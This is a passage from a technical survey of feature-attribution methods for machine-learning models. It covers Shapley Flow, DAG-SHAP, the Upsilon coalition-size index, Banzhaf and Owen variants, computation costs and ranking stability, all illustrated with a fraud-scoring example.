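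The method compares the case being explained with a reference case. Each edge passes the value of the feature at its start to the node at its end. While an edge is off, that node keeps using the value from the reference case. Switching off one edge at a time would miss redundant edges, as leave-one-out scores do, so the method switches edges on in many different orders. It starts at the root of the graph and follows one path to the output, switching on each edge along the way. Every edge on that path gets credit for the change in the output. The method then returns to the last branching point and follows the next path. It averages the credit over all possible orders of following the branches.

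In the copy example, with a reference case of (0, 0), the path from X₁ through X₂ raises the output from 0 to 10. Both edges on that path get 10, and the direct edge from X₁ to the output gets 0. The edges that enter the model carry 0 from X₁ and 10 from X₂, which are the marginal Shapley values. The same graph also gives the asymmetric score of X₁, which is the total of 10 on the edges that leave it. Wang and colleagues prove that no other edge scores satisfy their axioms. The main axioms require that the scores across any cut between root and output add up to the full difference, and that an edge has the same score in every cut that includes it.

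Shapley Flow is closely related to the Owen value. Suppose the root branches to the amount and to a "login" node, which branches to L, P and V. Shapley Flow finishes one branch before it starts another, so the login signals always join consecutively. The edges into the four signals therefore carry their Owen values, and the edge from the root to the login node carries the group's 35 points. With more levels of branching, the scores are nested Owen values, a link that Miroshnikov and colleagues also note for games played on graphs. However, the arrows in such a tree may mean only "contains". A partition tree has players only at its ends, so it cannot represent a VPN signal that the model reads directly and that also causes another signal.

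Wang and colleagues applied the method to a survival model trained on health data from 9,932 people. They compared a 40-year-old with a reference person aged 35. Age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 under the marginal value function and by 0.16 under the asymmetric Shapley value, which includes its effect through blood pressure. Under the conditional value function, age appeared to lower the risk by 0.26. The 40-year-old's blood magnesium level is typical of someone older, so in orders where magnesium joined first, learning the true age lowered the estimate. Magnesium does not cause age, so an index that follows the causal structure excludes those orders.

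### Intervening on edges

Shapley Flow's scores add up across any one cut, but not across features. Adding the outgoing edges of each feature in the copy example gives 10 for X₁ and 10 for X₂, twice the output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, wanted edge scores that also yield one score per feature and the correct total. A directed acyclic graph is a set of arrows that never form a loop, and they call their method DAG-SHAP. It works as follows:

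1. Each edge is a player, including the edges from features to the output.
2. An edge that is on passes on its parent feature's actual value in the case being explained. An edge that is off passes on whatever value the parent has in a simulated case. The same parent can have some edges on and others off.
3. The value of a set of edges is the model's average output over many simulated cases with those edges on.
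4. Edges join one at a time, in every order in which the edges into a feature precede the edges out of it. An edge's score is its average marginal contribution.
5. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

For the copy example DAG-SHAP gives 10 and 0, just like the asymmetric Shapley value. The two methods differ when a cause also interacts with its own effect. In an example from the paper's appendix, the output is X₁X₂, where X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1. Both features equal 1 in the case being explained, and an absent X₁ counts as 0. The asymmetric index sets X₁ first, which brings the expected output to ½, and X₂ adds the other ½. DAG-SHAP has three players and three possible orders:

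| Order | X₁→X₂ adds | X₁→output adds | X₂→output adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁→X₂, X₁→output, X₂→output | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| X₁→X₂, X₂→output, X₁→output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₁→output, X₁→X₂, X₂→output | ½ | 0 | ½ |

X₁ gets ⅔ and X₂ gets ⅓. X₁ gains from the second ordering, in which its direct edge joins after X₂ has already reached the output. The asymmetric index excludes this ordering because it sets everything about X₁ at once. Sun and colleagues go too far in calling the even split incorrect, since half the output is what one would expect after learning only X₁.

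They offer proofs of eight properties. Four are standard: additivity, equal scores for models with equal outputs, a non-zero score for a feature that alone accounts for a difference in output, and zero for a feature with no influence of its own. The other four are meant to separate DAG-SHAP from its rivals. They are efficiency and the following three:

- *Causality*: scores depend on the effects of interventions and not on mere correlations.
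- *Externality*: a feature can gain from cooperating with the features it influences.
- *Exogeneity*: a feature gets credit only for variation of its own and not for what it inherits from its causes.

Of the eight methods they compare, only DAG-SHAP has all four properties. This result is weaker than Shapley's uniqueness theorem because it does not rule out other rules with the same properties. The comparison is also unfair to Shapley Flow. They mark it as failing exogeneity because it leaves out variation that arises partway along a path, but Wang and colleagues represented that variation in their Shapley Flow experiments by giving each feature a separate source of noise with its own edge.

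The experiments measure how far each method's scores lie from a benchmark, on simulated data, census data and data on young men's wages. The figures below are mean absolute errors for neural networks:

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Shapley, marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Shapley, conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal Shapley, all orders | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
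| Asymmetric Shapley | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest to the benchmark with XGBoost models on all three datasets, even after correction for sampling error. But the way the benchmark was built nearly guarantees this result. Sun and colleagues split every feature that has several outgoing edges into copies with one edge each, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. Ordering these copies is the same as ordering edges, so the benchmark is essentially DAG-SHAP calculated another way. The errors show that the sampling procedure works and that the other indices measure something else, but not which index explains a model best. Shapley Flow was not tested.

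### When the causal graph is wrong

All these methods depend on a causal graph or at least a partial order, and mistakes in it cause mistakes in the scores. If the analyst draws the arrow in the copy example from X₂ to X₁, DAG-SHAP gives 0 and 10 instead of 10 and 0. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data, because both directions produce the same data.

An arrow can change the scores even when its causal effect is zero. Heskes and colleagues take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow from X₁ to X₂ with zero effect, the asymmetric scores become 0 for X₁ and ½ for X₂. Edge intervention only partly fixes this. The extra arrow still rules out some orders of the other two edges, and by the steps above the DAG-SHAP scores become ⅙ for X₁ and ⅓ for X₂.

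Sun and colleagues do not test this risk. Their benchmark uses the same graph as the method, so a wrong arrow would distort both in the same way. Wang and colleagues call the graph for their health data an oversimplification that serves only as an illustration. They defend relying on a graph by arguing that some causal relations are well established, particularly in medicine, that methods for estimating graphs are improving, and that existing indices already make unstated causal assumptions. The marginal value function, for example, corresponds to a graph with no arrows between features. This last argument is fair against anyone who uses marginal scores to predict what happens when a feature changes in the real world. It is weaker against an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, because the engineer can set each input separately.

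A more practical reply is to use a partial order, which lets the analyst leave out what is unknown. If a traveller turns on a VPN because they are abroad, the location causes both the VPN and the foreign IP address, and the asymmetric index would move all 27.5 login points from V to L. A bank that is sure L and V both precede P, but cannot tell which of the two came first, can impose only the restriction it is sure of. L and V then get 13.75 each, and P gets 0.

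## How many features are needed: scores by coalition size

Every index so far gives scores to signals, groups or arrows. A bank with unreliable data feeds may care more about how many signals it needs before the model's score becomes high than about which ones arrive. An index for this question gives one score to each coalition size.

Vicenç Torra proposed such an index, the *Upsilon value*, in 2024 for monotone games. Naudot and colleagues, with Torra among them, extend it to games in which adding a player can lower v. Let v̄(c) be the average value of all coalitions with c players:

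$$\bar v(c) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{c}} \sum_{|S|=c} v(S), \qquad \Upsilon_c(v) = \bar v(c) - \bar v(c-1)$$

The score for size c is therefore the average gain when a coalition grows from c − 1 players to c. In the fraud example, three of the six pairs contain the amount (A) and are worth 60, and the other three contain only login signals and are worth 20, so the average pair is worth 40. The other sizes work the same way:

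| Size | Coalitions | Lowest value | Highest value | Average value | Upsilon value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

The Upsilon value also follows from the joining orders behind the Shapley value. Each row below covers six of the 24 orders and lists what the signal in each position adds:

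| Position of A | 1st signal | 2nd signal | 3rd signal | 4th signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| third | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| last | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 17.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 10 |

The Shapley value averages these contributions by player and the Upsilon value averages them by position, so both sets of scores add up to 60. The second position scores highest because it is the first at which the amount and the login evidence can both be present. The fourth position averages 10 points because the last signal adds 40 points if it is the amount and nothing if it is a login signal.

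### Arrivals and failures

The quantity is older than its name. Yager (2001), in *Characterizing Fuzzy Measures Used in Uncertainty Representation*, defined it as the "cardinality index" of a fuzzy measure (a monotone game with v(N) = 1). Yager used such games to represent how certain someone is that an unknown value lies in a given set. Marichal and Mathonet (2013), in *On the cardinality index of fuzzy measures*, suggested applying the index to cooperative games. They also showed that its numbers are the same as those in the *signature*, which Samaniego introduced in reliability engineering in 1985, but in reverse order. *Symmetric approximations of pseudo-Boolean functions with applications to influence indexes* (2010) derives both as special cases of a more general index.

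If a machine's components fail one at a time, with every order equally likely, the k-th entry of its signature is the probability that the k-th failure stops the machine. The bank can use the same idea if it blocks payments that score at least 50. Let v be 1 for coalitions of signals that lead to a block and 0 for the others. No single signal leads to a block, but half of the pairs do, and so do three of the four sets of three. The Upsilon values are therefore 0, ½, ¼ and ¼. If the signals arrive in random order, these are the probabilities that the first, second, third or fourth one triggers the block.

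The same numbers apply in reverse order when feeds fail, if every order of failure is equally likely. The first failure lifts the block with probability ¼, the second with probability ¼ and the third with probability ½. A block therefore survives one failure with probability ¾ and two with probability ½, but it never survives three. The Shapley values of this game, ¾ for the amount and 1/12 for each login signal, are the probabilities that each signal's failure lifts the block. Barlow and Proschan defined an importance index this way in 1975, and Marichal and Mathonet note that it equals the Shapley value under this assumption.

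These probabilities hold only if every feed is equally likely to fail next. If the VPN lookup often fails and the amount is always available, a block is much safer than the signature suggests.

### The Banzhaf and Owen versions

Naudot and colleagues derive further indices by taking all the contributions that a single-player index counts, with their weights, and sorting them by the size of the coalition that results. For the Shapley value this gives the Upsilon value again. The Banzhaf and Owen values give different profiles:

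| Version | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsilon (Shapley) | 17.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Banzhaf | 8.75 | 33.75 | 15 | 5 | 62.5 |
| Owen, with groups {A} and {L, P, V} | 15 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

The Banzhaf version multiplies each Upsilon value by a factor that depends only on the number of players and the size:

$$\frac{n\binom{n-1}{c-1}}{2^{n-1}}\,\Upsilon_c(v)$$

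The factor reflects the number of ways a coalition can grow by one signal. There are four ways to add a signal to the empty coalition, 12 ways to add one to a single signal, 12 to a pair and four to a set of three. The Banzhaf value gives each of these 32 steps a weight of ⅛, so the four sizes get factors of ½, 3/2, 3/2 and ½. The Upsilon value weights all sizes equally, regardless of how many steps lead to each.

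The Banzhaf factors are unhelpful when the question is how much evidence is enough. In an example from Naudot and colleagues, coalitions of one, two and three players are worth 3, 5 and 6. Each extra player adds less than the one before, so the Upsilon values are 3, 2 and 1. The Banzhaf version gives 2.25, 3 and 0.75, ranking the second player first only because there are more ways to add a player to form a pair than to form a single-player coalition. The distortion grows with the number of players. If any one of ten signals is enough to raise v from 0 to 1, the Upsilon value for size 1 is 1, while the Banzhaf version is about 0.02. Both are zero for every other size.

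The Owen value uses only the orders in which the amount comes first or last, so its profile is the average of the top and bottom rows of the table of joining orders. The third signal to join scores zero because in both rows it is a login signal that follows another login signal.

The 20 points for size 4 come from orders in which the amount is added after three redundant login signals, so it is the fourth signal but only the second kind of evidence. They do not mean that the model needs four signals. The bank can count kinds of evidence directly by computing the Upsilon value of the merged game. In that game, one group alone is worth 10 or 20, an average of 15, and the second group adds the remaining 45.

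Counting groups also keeps redundant records from distorting the profile. If the bank recorded ten interchangeable login signals instead of three, the Upsilon values would be 19.1 for the first feature added, 8.2 for the second and 3.6 for each of the other nine. The model would seem to accumulate evidence slowly, although one login signal and the amount would still bring the score to 60. The later gains reflect the rising chance that a random set includes the amount. The merged game would still give 15 and 45.

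The bank needs none of these versions if it knows the order in which its signals arrive. When the login always comes first, the successive gains are 20, 0, 0 and 40.

### Principles without identities

The axioms for single players have to be reworded when the scores belong to coalition sizes. *Efficiency* requires the scores of all sizes to add up to v(N). *Dummy cardinality* replaces the null player axiom. If adding a player to reach size c always changes the value by the same amount h, no matter who joins or who is already present, the score for c must be h. *Absolute anonymity* requires every score to stay the same when the players are renamed.

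Naudot and colleagues also define a leave-one-out version, v(N) − v̄(c), which is the average amount by which coalitions of size c fall short of the full coalition. In the fraud example, its values are 42.5, 20, 10 and 0. *Counterfactuality* now requires a score to have the same sign as this shortfall. *Success* still requires at least one non-zero score unless v is zero everywhere.

| Principle | Upsilon | Banzhaf version | Owen version | Leave-one-out version |
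|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dummy cardinality | yes | no | yes | no |
| Absolute anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | no | no | no | no |
| Counterfactuality | no | no | no | yes |

The Banzhaf version fails dummy cardinality even when v counts the players present. With three players, each player who joins raises v by 1, but the scores for coalition sizes 1, 2 and 3 are ¾, 3/2 and ¾.

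The Owen version satisfies absolute anonymity only if renaming the players also renames them within the groups. If the amount (A) and the location mismatch (L) swapped roles in the fraud example while the groups stayed {A} and {L, P, V}, its profile would change from 15, 25, 0 and 20 to 18.3, 21.7, 13.3 and 6.7. Naudot and colleagues reasonably argue that renaming the players without the groups would be meaningless, but the Owen version still depends on which players are grouped together.

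Success fails for all four because of a game with two players:

$$v(\{x_1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{x_2\}) = -1, \qquad v(\{x_1, x_2\}) = 0$$

The average value is 0 at size 1 and 0 at size 2, so every score is 0 in every version, provided that each player forms its own group in the Owen version. The Shapley values, 1 and −1, describe the model perfectly. Averaging over players hides the fact that one feature raises the output and the other lowers it. Naudot and colleagues attribute the failure to gains and losses that cancel across different sizes, but here they cancel within size 1. Like Shapley values, the Upsilon values can all be zero only if v(N) is zero. A payment with a score of 60 therefore always has at least one non-zero Upsilon value, but a payment whose warning signs and reassuring signs balance may have only zeros.

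Dummy cardinality gives less protection against irrelevant features than the null player axiom did. If the fraud model also received the customer's account number and ignored it, the signals' Shapley values would stay the same, but the Upsilon values would change to 14, 17, 13, 8 and 8. This is because some coalitions of each size would now contain a useless member. An analyst should remove features that the model ignores before asking how many features it needs.

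### Accumulated evidence and dominant features

Naudot and colleagues recommend scores by size when the question is how many features matter, for example whether a few dominant features drive the predictions or all features are similarly predictive. A result in Yager's paper shows that the Upsilon value cannot make that particular distinction. Whenever the value of a coalition is the sum of its members' separate values, every size gets the same score, however unequal the members are. Four models with four signals and a full score of 60 show what the index does distinguish:

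| Model | Shapley values | Upsilon values, sizes 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One signal adds 60, the others nothing | 60, 0, 0, 0 | 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| Each signal adds 15 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| Any one signal is enough for 60 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 60, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only all four together give 60 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0, 0, 0, 60 |

The Shapley values separate the top two models, one with a dominant signal and one without, but give the same scores for the last three. The Upsilon values separate those three but not the top two. Yager calls the two indices "orthogonal" for this reason. High scores at small coalition sizes mean that features can substitute for one another, and high scores at large sizes mean that they depend on one another. To see whether a few features dominate, an analyst should look at the Shapley values instead.

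Yager also condenses the profile into one number, the *attitudinal character*:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c=1}^{n} (n-c)\,\frac{\Upsilon_c(v)}{v(N)}$$

Yager's games have v(N) = 1, so dividing by v(N) only adapts the formula to games with other totals. In a monotone game, the result is 1 if any one feature is enough, 0 if the model needs all of them, and ½ if the features simply add up. Yager interprets 1 as optimism and 0 as pessimism about missing information. The fraud example scores 0.60, close to ½, although its signals are far from additive, because the overlap among the login signals raises the score and the bonus for combining them with the amount lowers it. The full profile is more informative and takes no extra work.

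Asking how many features are needed fits best when the players are interchangeable before they report, as with identical sensors or the models in an ensemble. Naudot and colleagues intend the question more broadly, for systems that must collect enough supporting evidence before flagging a payment or granting access. In their fraud classifier, the strongest evidence for an account takeover emerges only once enough of the relevant signals are present together. A bank could use scores by coalition size to decide how long to wait for missing data, provided it cannot control which data arrive first.

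### What an average over coalitions hides

Marichal and Mathonet make the loss of information precise. They prove that, among games in which a coalition's value depends only on its size, the one that assigns v̄(c) to each coalition of size c approximates the original game with the smallest squared error, if every size has the same total weight. The Upsilon values are the differences between this approximation's values at consecutive sizes, just as Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best approximation with one number per feature.

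In the fraud example, the approximation is good for single signals, with errors of at most 7.5 points. It is off by 20 points for every pair, because the average is 40 and each pair is worth either 20 or 60. For sets of three, the average of 50 is 10 points too low for the three sets that include the amount and 30 points too high for the set of all login signals.

The lowest and highest values at each coalition size show how much the values vary around the average. Finding them takes little extra work because the analyst has already computed the values that go into the average. Two signals can be enough to raise the score to 60, but even three may raise it only to 20. If the bank acted on every payment with two signals, it would treat a foreign IP address with a VPN the same as a foreign IP address with an unusual amount.

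## Computing the indices and comparing their rankings

Four signals form only 16 coalitions, so you can compute the fraud example's scores by hand. Each further signal doubles the number of coalitions, so with many signals most of the indices need a shortcut or an estimate. Random errors in the estimates can change a ranking as much as switching to a different index would.

### What exact scores cost

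Suppose the bank's full model has 30 features in six groups of five. In general, n is the number of features, m is the number of groups and s is the size of a group.

| Scores | Coalition values needed | With 30 features in 6 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, all features | n + 1 | 31 |
| Merged game, all groups | 2ᵐ | 64 |
| Owen, members of one group | 2ᵐ⁻¹⁺ˢ | 1,024 |
| Owen, all features | – | 5,824 |
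| Shapley, Banzhaf or Upsilon | 2ⁿ | 1,073,741,824 |

Computing the Owen value requires evaluating on the order of 2ᵐ⁺ˢ coalitions, because each coalition splits at most one group. While one group is split, the other five are each wholly present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. The split group's own members also have 32 combinations, so each group needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 coalitions. The total for all six groups is slightly less than 6 × 1,024 because they share the 64 coalitions made up of whole groups.

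Under the marginal value function, each coalition value is an average over a background dataset, so the number of model calls is the number of coalitions times the number of background cases. With 100 background cases and a model that handles a million inputs a second, exact Shapley values for one payment would take about 30 hours to compute, while the Owen values would take 0.6 seconds.

### Sampling joining orders and coalitions

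The usual way to estimate Shapley values is to draw joining orders at random and average each feature's marginal contributions. One order of 30 features needs 31 coalition values and gives every feature one contribution. The contributions in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates do too.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the fraud example, the contribution of the amount (A) is 10 in a quarter of the orders and 40 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 13. The standard deviation for the location mismatch (L) is 15. After 100 orders, the typical errors are 1.3 and 1.5 points, easily small enough to separate A at 32.5 from L at 9.17. But L, P and V have equal Shapley values, so a sample of this size will usually put one of them ahead of the others by chance.

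For Banzhaf values, the analyst flips a coin for each of the other features to decide whether to include it, and records the contribution to the resulting coalition. The standard deviation is then 9.9 for A and 16.9 for L. The estimate is less noisy than Shapley's for A, because A's weak contribution turns up less often, and noisier for L, because L's largest contribution turns up more often.

In larger games, nearly all coalitions drawn by coin flips are medium-sized. A Shapley estimate also depends on what a feature adds when almost none or almost all of the other features are present. If those contributions are unusual, the estimate will have higher variance.

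Another advantage of the Banzhaf value is that each sampled coalition helps to score every feature, because a feature's value is the average value of coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that do not. With 1,000 coalition values and 30 features, each feature's score uses about 500 coalitions with it and 500 without. The same number of coalition values covers only about 32 joining orders, which give 32 contributions per feature. However, reusing coalitions adds noise, because both averages also vary with the other features in the coalition, and it helps mainly when there are many features.

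KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression. Like the approximation that Patel and colleagues use for Banzhaf values, it fits a formula with one number per feature to the coalition values, but it weights the coalitions unequally:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With 30 features, the single-feature coalitions have a total weight of 1, while the far more numerous 15-feature coalitions have a total weight of 0.13.

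The Shapley value is the average of the binomial scores over all probabilities θ. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this fact by estimating the score at several values of θ and combining the estimates. If each feature joined with probability θ, the coalition sizes would cluster around θn, so the method spreads its samples more evenly over the sizes and reweights them to correct for this. The "Owen" in its name refers to Guillermo Owen's formula for the Shapley value, not to his value for grouped players.

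To estimate the Owen value, *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* samples subsets of a group's members and, for each subset, estimates the whole group's Shapley value from a second sample, so the two sample sizes multiply. Sizes also multiply when an analyst averages each sampled coalition over a full background dataset. With 10,000 coalitions and 10,000 background cases, this requires 100 million model calls. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* avoids this by drawing one new background case with each sampled coalition. Its error still shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the computation grows only in proportion to that number.

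### When exact scores are feasible

Some models have enough structure to make sampling unnecessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every game. Barceló and colleagues identified which models are exceptions, for any index whose weights depend only on coalition size. If the features are independent, computing such an index is little harder than computing the model's expected output.

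The fraud example shows how this works. Let each login signal be present with probability z/(1 + z). A's expected contribution, multiplied by (1 + z)³, is

$$10 + 120z + 120z^2 + 40z^3$$

The coefficients are A's total contributions to coalitions of zero, one, two and three login signals. An analyst who can compute the expected contribution at four values of z can solve for the four coefficients without listing any coalitions. Applying the Shapley weights to them gives A a Shapley value of 10/4 + 120/12 + 120/12 + 40/4 = 32.5. Each expected contribution is the difference between two expected outputs, so a model with 30 features requires 60 expected outputs per feature, two at each of 30 values of z. The Banzhaf value requires only two, both at z = 1.

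Exact scores are therefore feasible for linear regression and decision trees, whose expected outputs are easy to compute, but not in general for logistic regression when the output being explained is a probability. The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so an analyst who explains them instead can compute the scores almost immediately.

Conversely, if the index gives some weight to the empty coalition and is easy to compute for all features, then the expected output is also easy to compute. Shapley and Banzhaf both give the empty coalition some weight, so they are feasible for the same classes of models. The leave-one-out score gives it no weight and stays easy to compute even when the expected output is hard. The results do not cover dependent features, for which the conditional value function also requires a model of the data.

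Decision trees have fast algorithms of their own. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so additivity lets software score the leaves separately. One version of TreeSHAP is exact only in a qualified sense, because it fills in absent features using case counts stored inside the tree. *Approximation of group explainers* notes that the resulting game is neither the marginal nor the conditional one, and that two trees with identical outputs can get different scores.

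Rounding errors can also build up. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that the numerical error of Linear TreeShap, a very fast algorithm, can be up to 10¹⁵ times that of their own equally fast algorithm. Their algorithm weakens one reason Adam Karczmarz and colleagues gave in 2022 for recommending the Banzhaf value for trees, that it is more stable to compute.

### How different the rankings can be

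Two analysts may rank the same features differently because they used different indices or value functions, or because of sampling error.

The effect of the index alone can be isolated with a little algebra. For any index with weights q that depend only on coalition size, the difference between the scores of two players i and j is

$$I_i(v) - I_j(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \left(q_{|S|} + q_{|S|+1}\right)\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\right]$$

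If adding i is at least as good as adding j whatever else is present, every index in the family ranks i at least as high as j. The indices can disagree only when i is the better addition to some coalitions and j is the better addition to others. In the fraud example, L adds more than A when nothing else is present, and A adds more in every other case.

With three players, the bracketed weights are ½ for both Shapley and Banzhaf, whatever the size of S. The two indices therefore always rank three features, or three groups, in the same order. With four players they can already produce opposite rankings. Donald Saari and Katri Sieberg showed in 2001 how widely power indices can disagree about the same game, and a game with four numbered signals is enough to illustrate it:

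- A single signal with number t is worth 20 + 3t.
- A pair is worth 100 minus four times the sum of its numbers.
- A set of three is worth 100 plus three times the sum of its numbers.
- All four together are worth 130.

| Signal | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 33.5 | 32.83 | 32.17 | 31.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 39.25 | 39.75 | 40.25 | 40.75 |

The ranking reverses because the Banzhaf value gives more weight than the Shapley value to the scores of pairs, and less to the scores of coalitions of one or three. The game is monotone, meaning that adding a signal never lowers the score, so the reversal does not depend on signals that do. It does depend on the signals having similar values, since no two are more than two points apart under either index.

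### Shapley and Banzhaf rankings on real data

Real models seem to produce such reversals less often than theory allows. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) computes both indices from one value function, v. This function uses *contrastive sets*, the smallest sets of features that can change the prediction if their values change. Each set's weight is the number of such changes it allows, and v(S) is proportional to the total weight of the contrastive sets that contain at least one feature in S.

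The measure of agreement between two rankings runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top five features. For a decision tree and a 15-feature dataset about prisoners who reoffend, agreement between the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings was often 1. Agreement with the SHAP rankings varied widely between prisoners. For one prisoner, Banzhaf and SHAP had the same top four features (age, prison violations, prior convictions and crime against property), but in a different order.

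The high agreement between Shapley and Banzhaf is partly due to this value function. Each feature in a contrastive set of size k gets 1/k of the set's weight under Shapley and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under Banzhaf. These fractions are identical for sets of one or two features and differ only slightly for sets of three, but larger sets can reverse a ranking. For example, if each set has weight 1, a feature in three sets of four scores higher than a feature in one pair under Shapley (¾ against ½) but lower under Banzhaf (⅜ against ½). The disagreement with SHAP is partly due to its different value function. Sampling error may also have contributed for the decision trees, because Huang and colleagues estimated their SHAP scores with KernelSHAP.

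*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites an earlier study on trees that also found Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do.

Studies of data valuation, where the players are training examples, found more reason to choose between indices. There v(S) is typically the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S, which varies from one training run to the next. Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia argued in 2023 for the Banzhaf value because its ranking tolerates the most noise of any index in this family. The formula for score differences suggests why. An error of 4 points in v({L, P, V}) alone changes the gap between A and L by 4 points under leave-one-out, 1.33 under Shapley and 1 under Banzhaf. With 30 players, an error in the value of a coalition missing only one player has a weight of 1/29 under Shapley and almost none under Banzhaf.

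No index consistently gave the best ranking, however. Li and colleagues recall that Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, among others, found no universally best choice for ranking features or data. Part of the difficulty is deciding what makes a ranking good. Two common tests are *insertion*, which averages the model's outputs as features are added from the top of the ranking down, and *deletion*, which averages the outputs with only the lowest-ranked features present. A good ranking should score high on insertion and low on deletion.

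| Ranking in the fraud example | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A, L, P, V | 47.5 | 30 |
| L, A, P, V | 50 | 40 |

The ranking that starts with L does better on insertion, and the one that starts with A does better on deletion. Li and colleagues combine both aims into one objective, which is to find the set of features whose value most exceeds that of the remaining features. They prove that, with more than three features, any index that is linear in v has pairs of sets for which its scores are no better than a coin toss for predicting which set does better. An index reduces 2ⁿ values to n scores, so some differences between games must be lost. The proof concerns the worst case and does not show how often this matters. In their experiments, their own method does better on both tests, as expected, since it optimises the combined objective directly.

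There is less evidence about the Owen value. In the fraud example, merging the login signals reversed their ranking relative to the amount. Owen rankings can also differ from Shapley rankings, as they do for Naudot and colleagues' disease classifier. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* reports more accurate explanations than existing methods on image and tabular data, but it combines the Owen value with a new way of forming groups, so the improvement cannot be credited to the index alone.

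### The same method, run twice

Random error can be large enough to hide any difference between indices. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions repeatedly with the same method. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Features |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 |

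On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two kinds of neural network. They explained each test case five times, with a new background sample of 100 cases each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. In a separate experiment they kept the explainer fixed and retrained the model.

For the FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks, the three top-ranked features differed between two runs in 28 per cent of comparisons on German Credit, 30 per cent on Diabetes, 24 per cent on ACS Income and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. Even the top feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, against 4 to 6 per cent on German Credit and Diabetes. The scores themselves barely changed, and by ordinary distance almost no pair of runs differed by more than a randomised benchmark. But when several features have nearly equal scores, small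 errors can reorder them.

On Give Me Some Credit, the runs differed because each background sample of 100 people gave slightly different coalition values. Sampling coalitions cannot be the cause, since KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 matched the number of coalitions that ten features form. Switching to the Banzhaf value would not remove these errors, because they arise in v before any index is applied. A larger background sample helps, and with 1,600 people the top three features differed in 19 per cent of comparisons. But explaining the 9,000 test cases once with a background sample of 100 already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

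The K-means background method replaces the sample with 100 typical profiles. Its scores hardly changed from run to run, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset its top three features differed from those computed with the full background in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random samples. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a change of value function, not just an error. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the scores measure what the analyst wants to know.

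Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk, yet the top three features differed in all ten comparisons, and the loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant was an extreme case, since for the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

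### Different value functions in front of analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether any of this matters to the people who read explanations. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, judged 3,735 cases as risky or not. The cases came from datasets on maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the score of a logistic regression or a LightGBM model, either alone or with the four features that had the largest Shapley values.

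The eight explanation variants all used the Shapley value but filled in absent features differently. A neural network trained for each variant predicted the scores, so that all variants were equally fast. The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation; for clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation. The last column shows how often the network and a long KernelSHAP run ranked the same feature first.

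| Absent features replaced by | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence | Top feature matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 90% |
| Means | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 83% |
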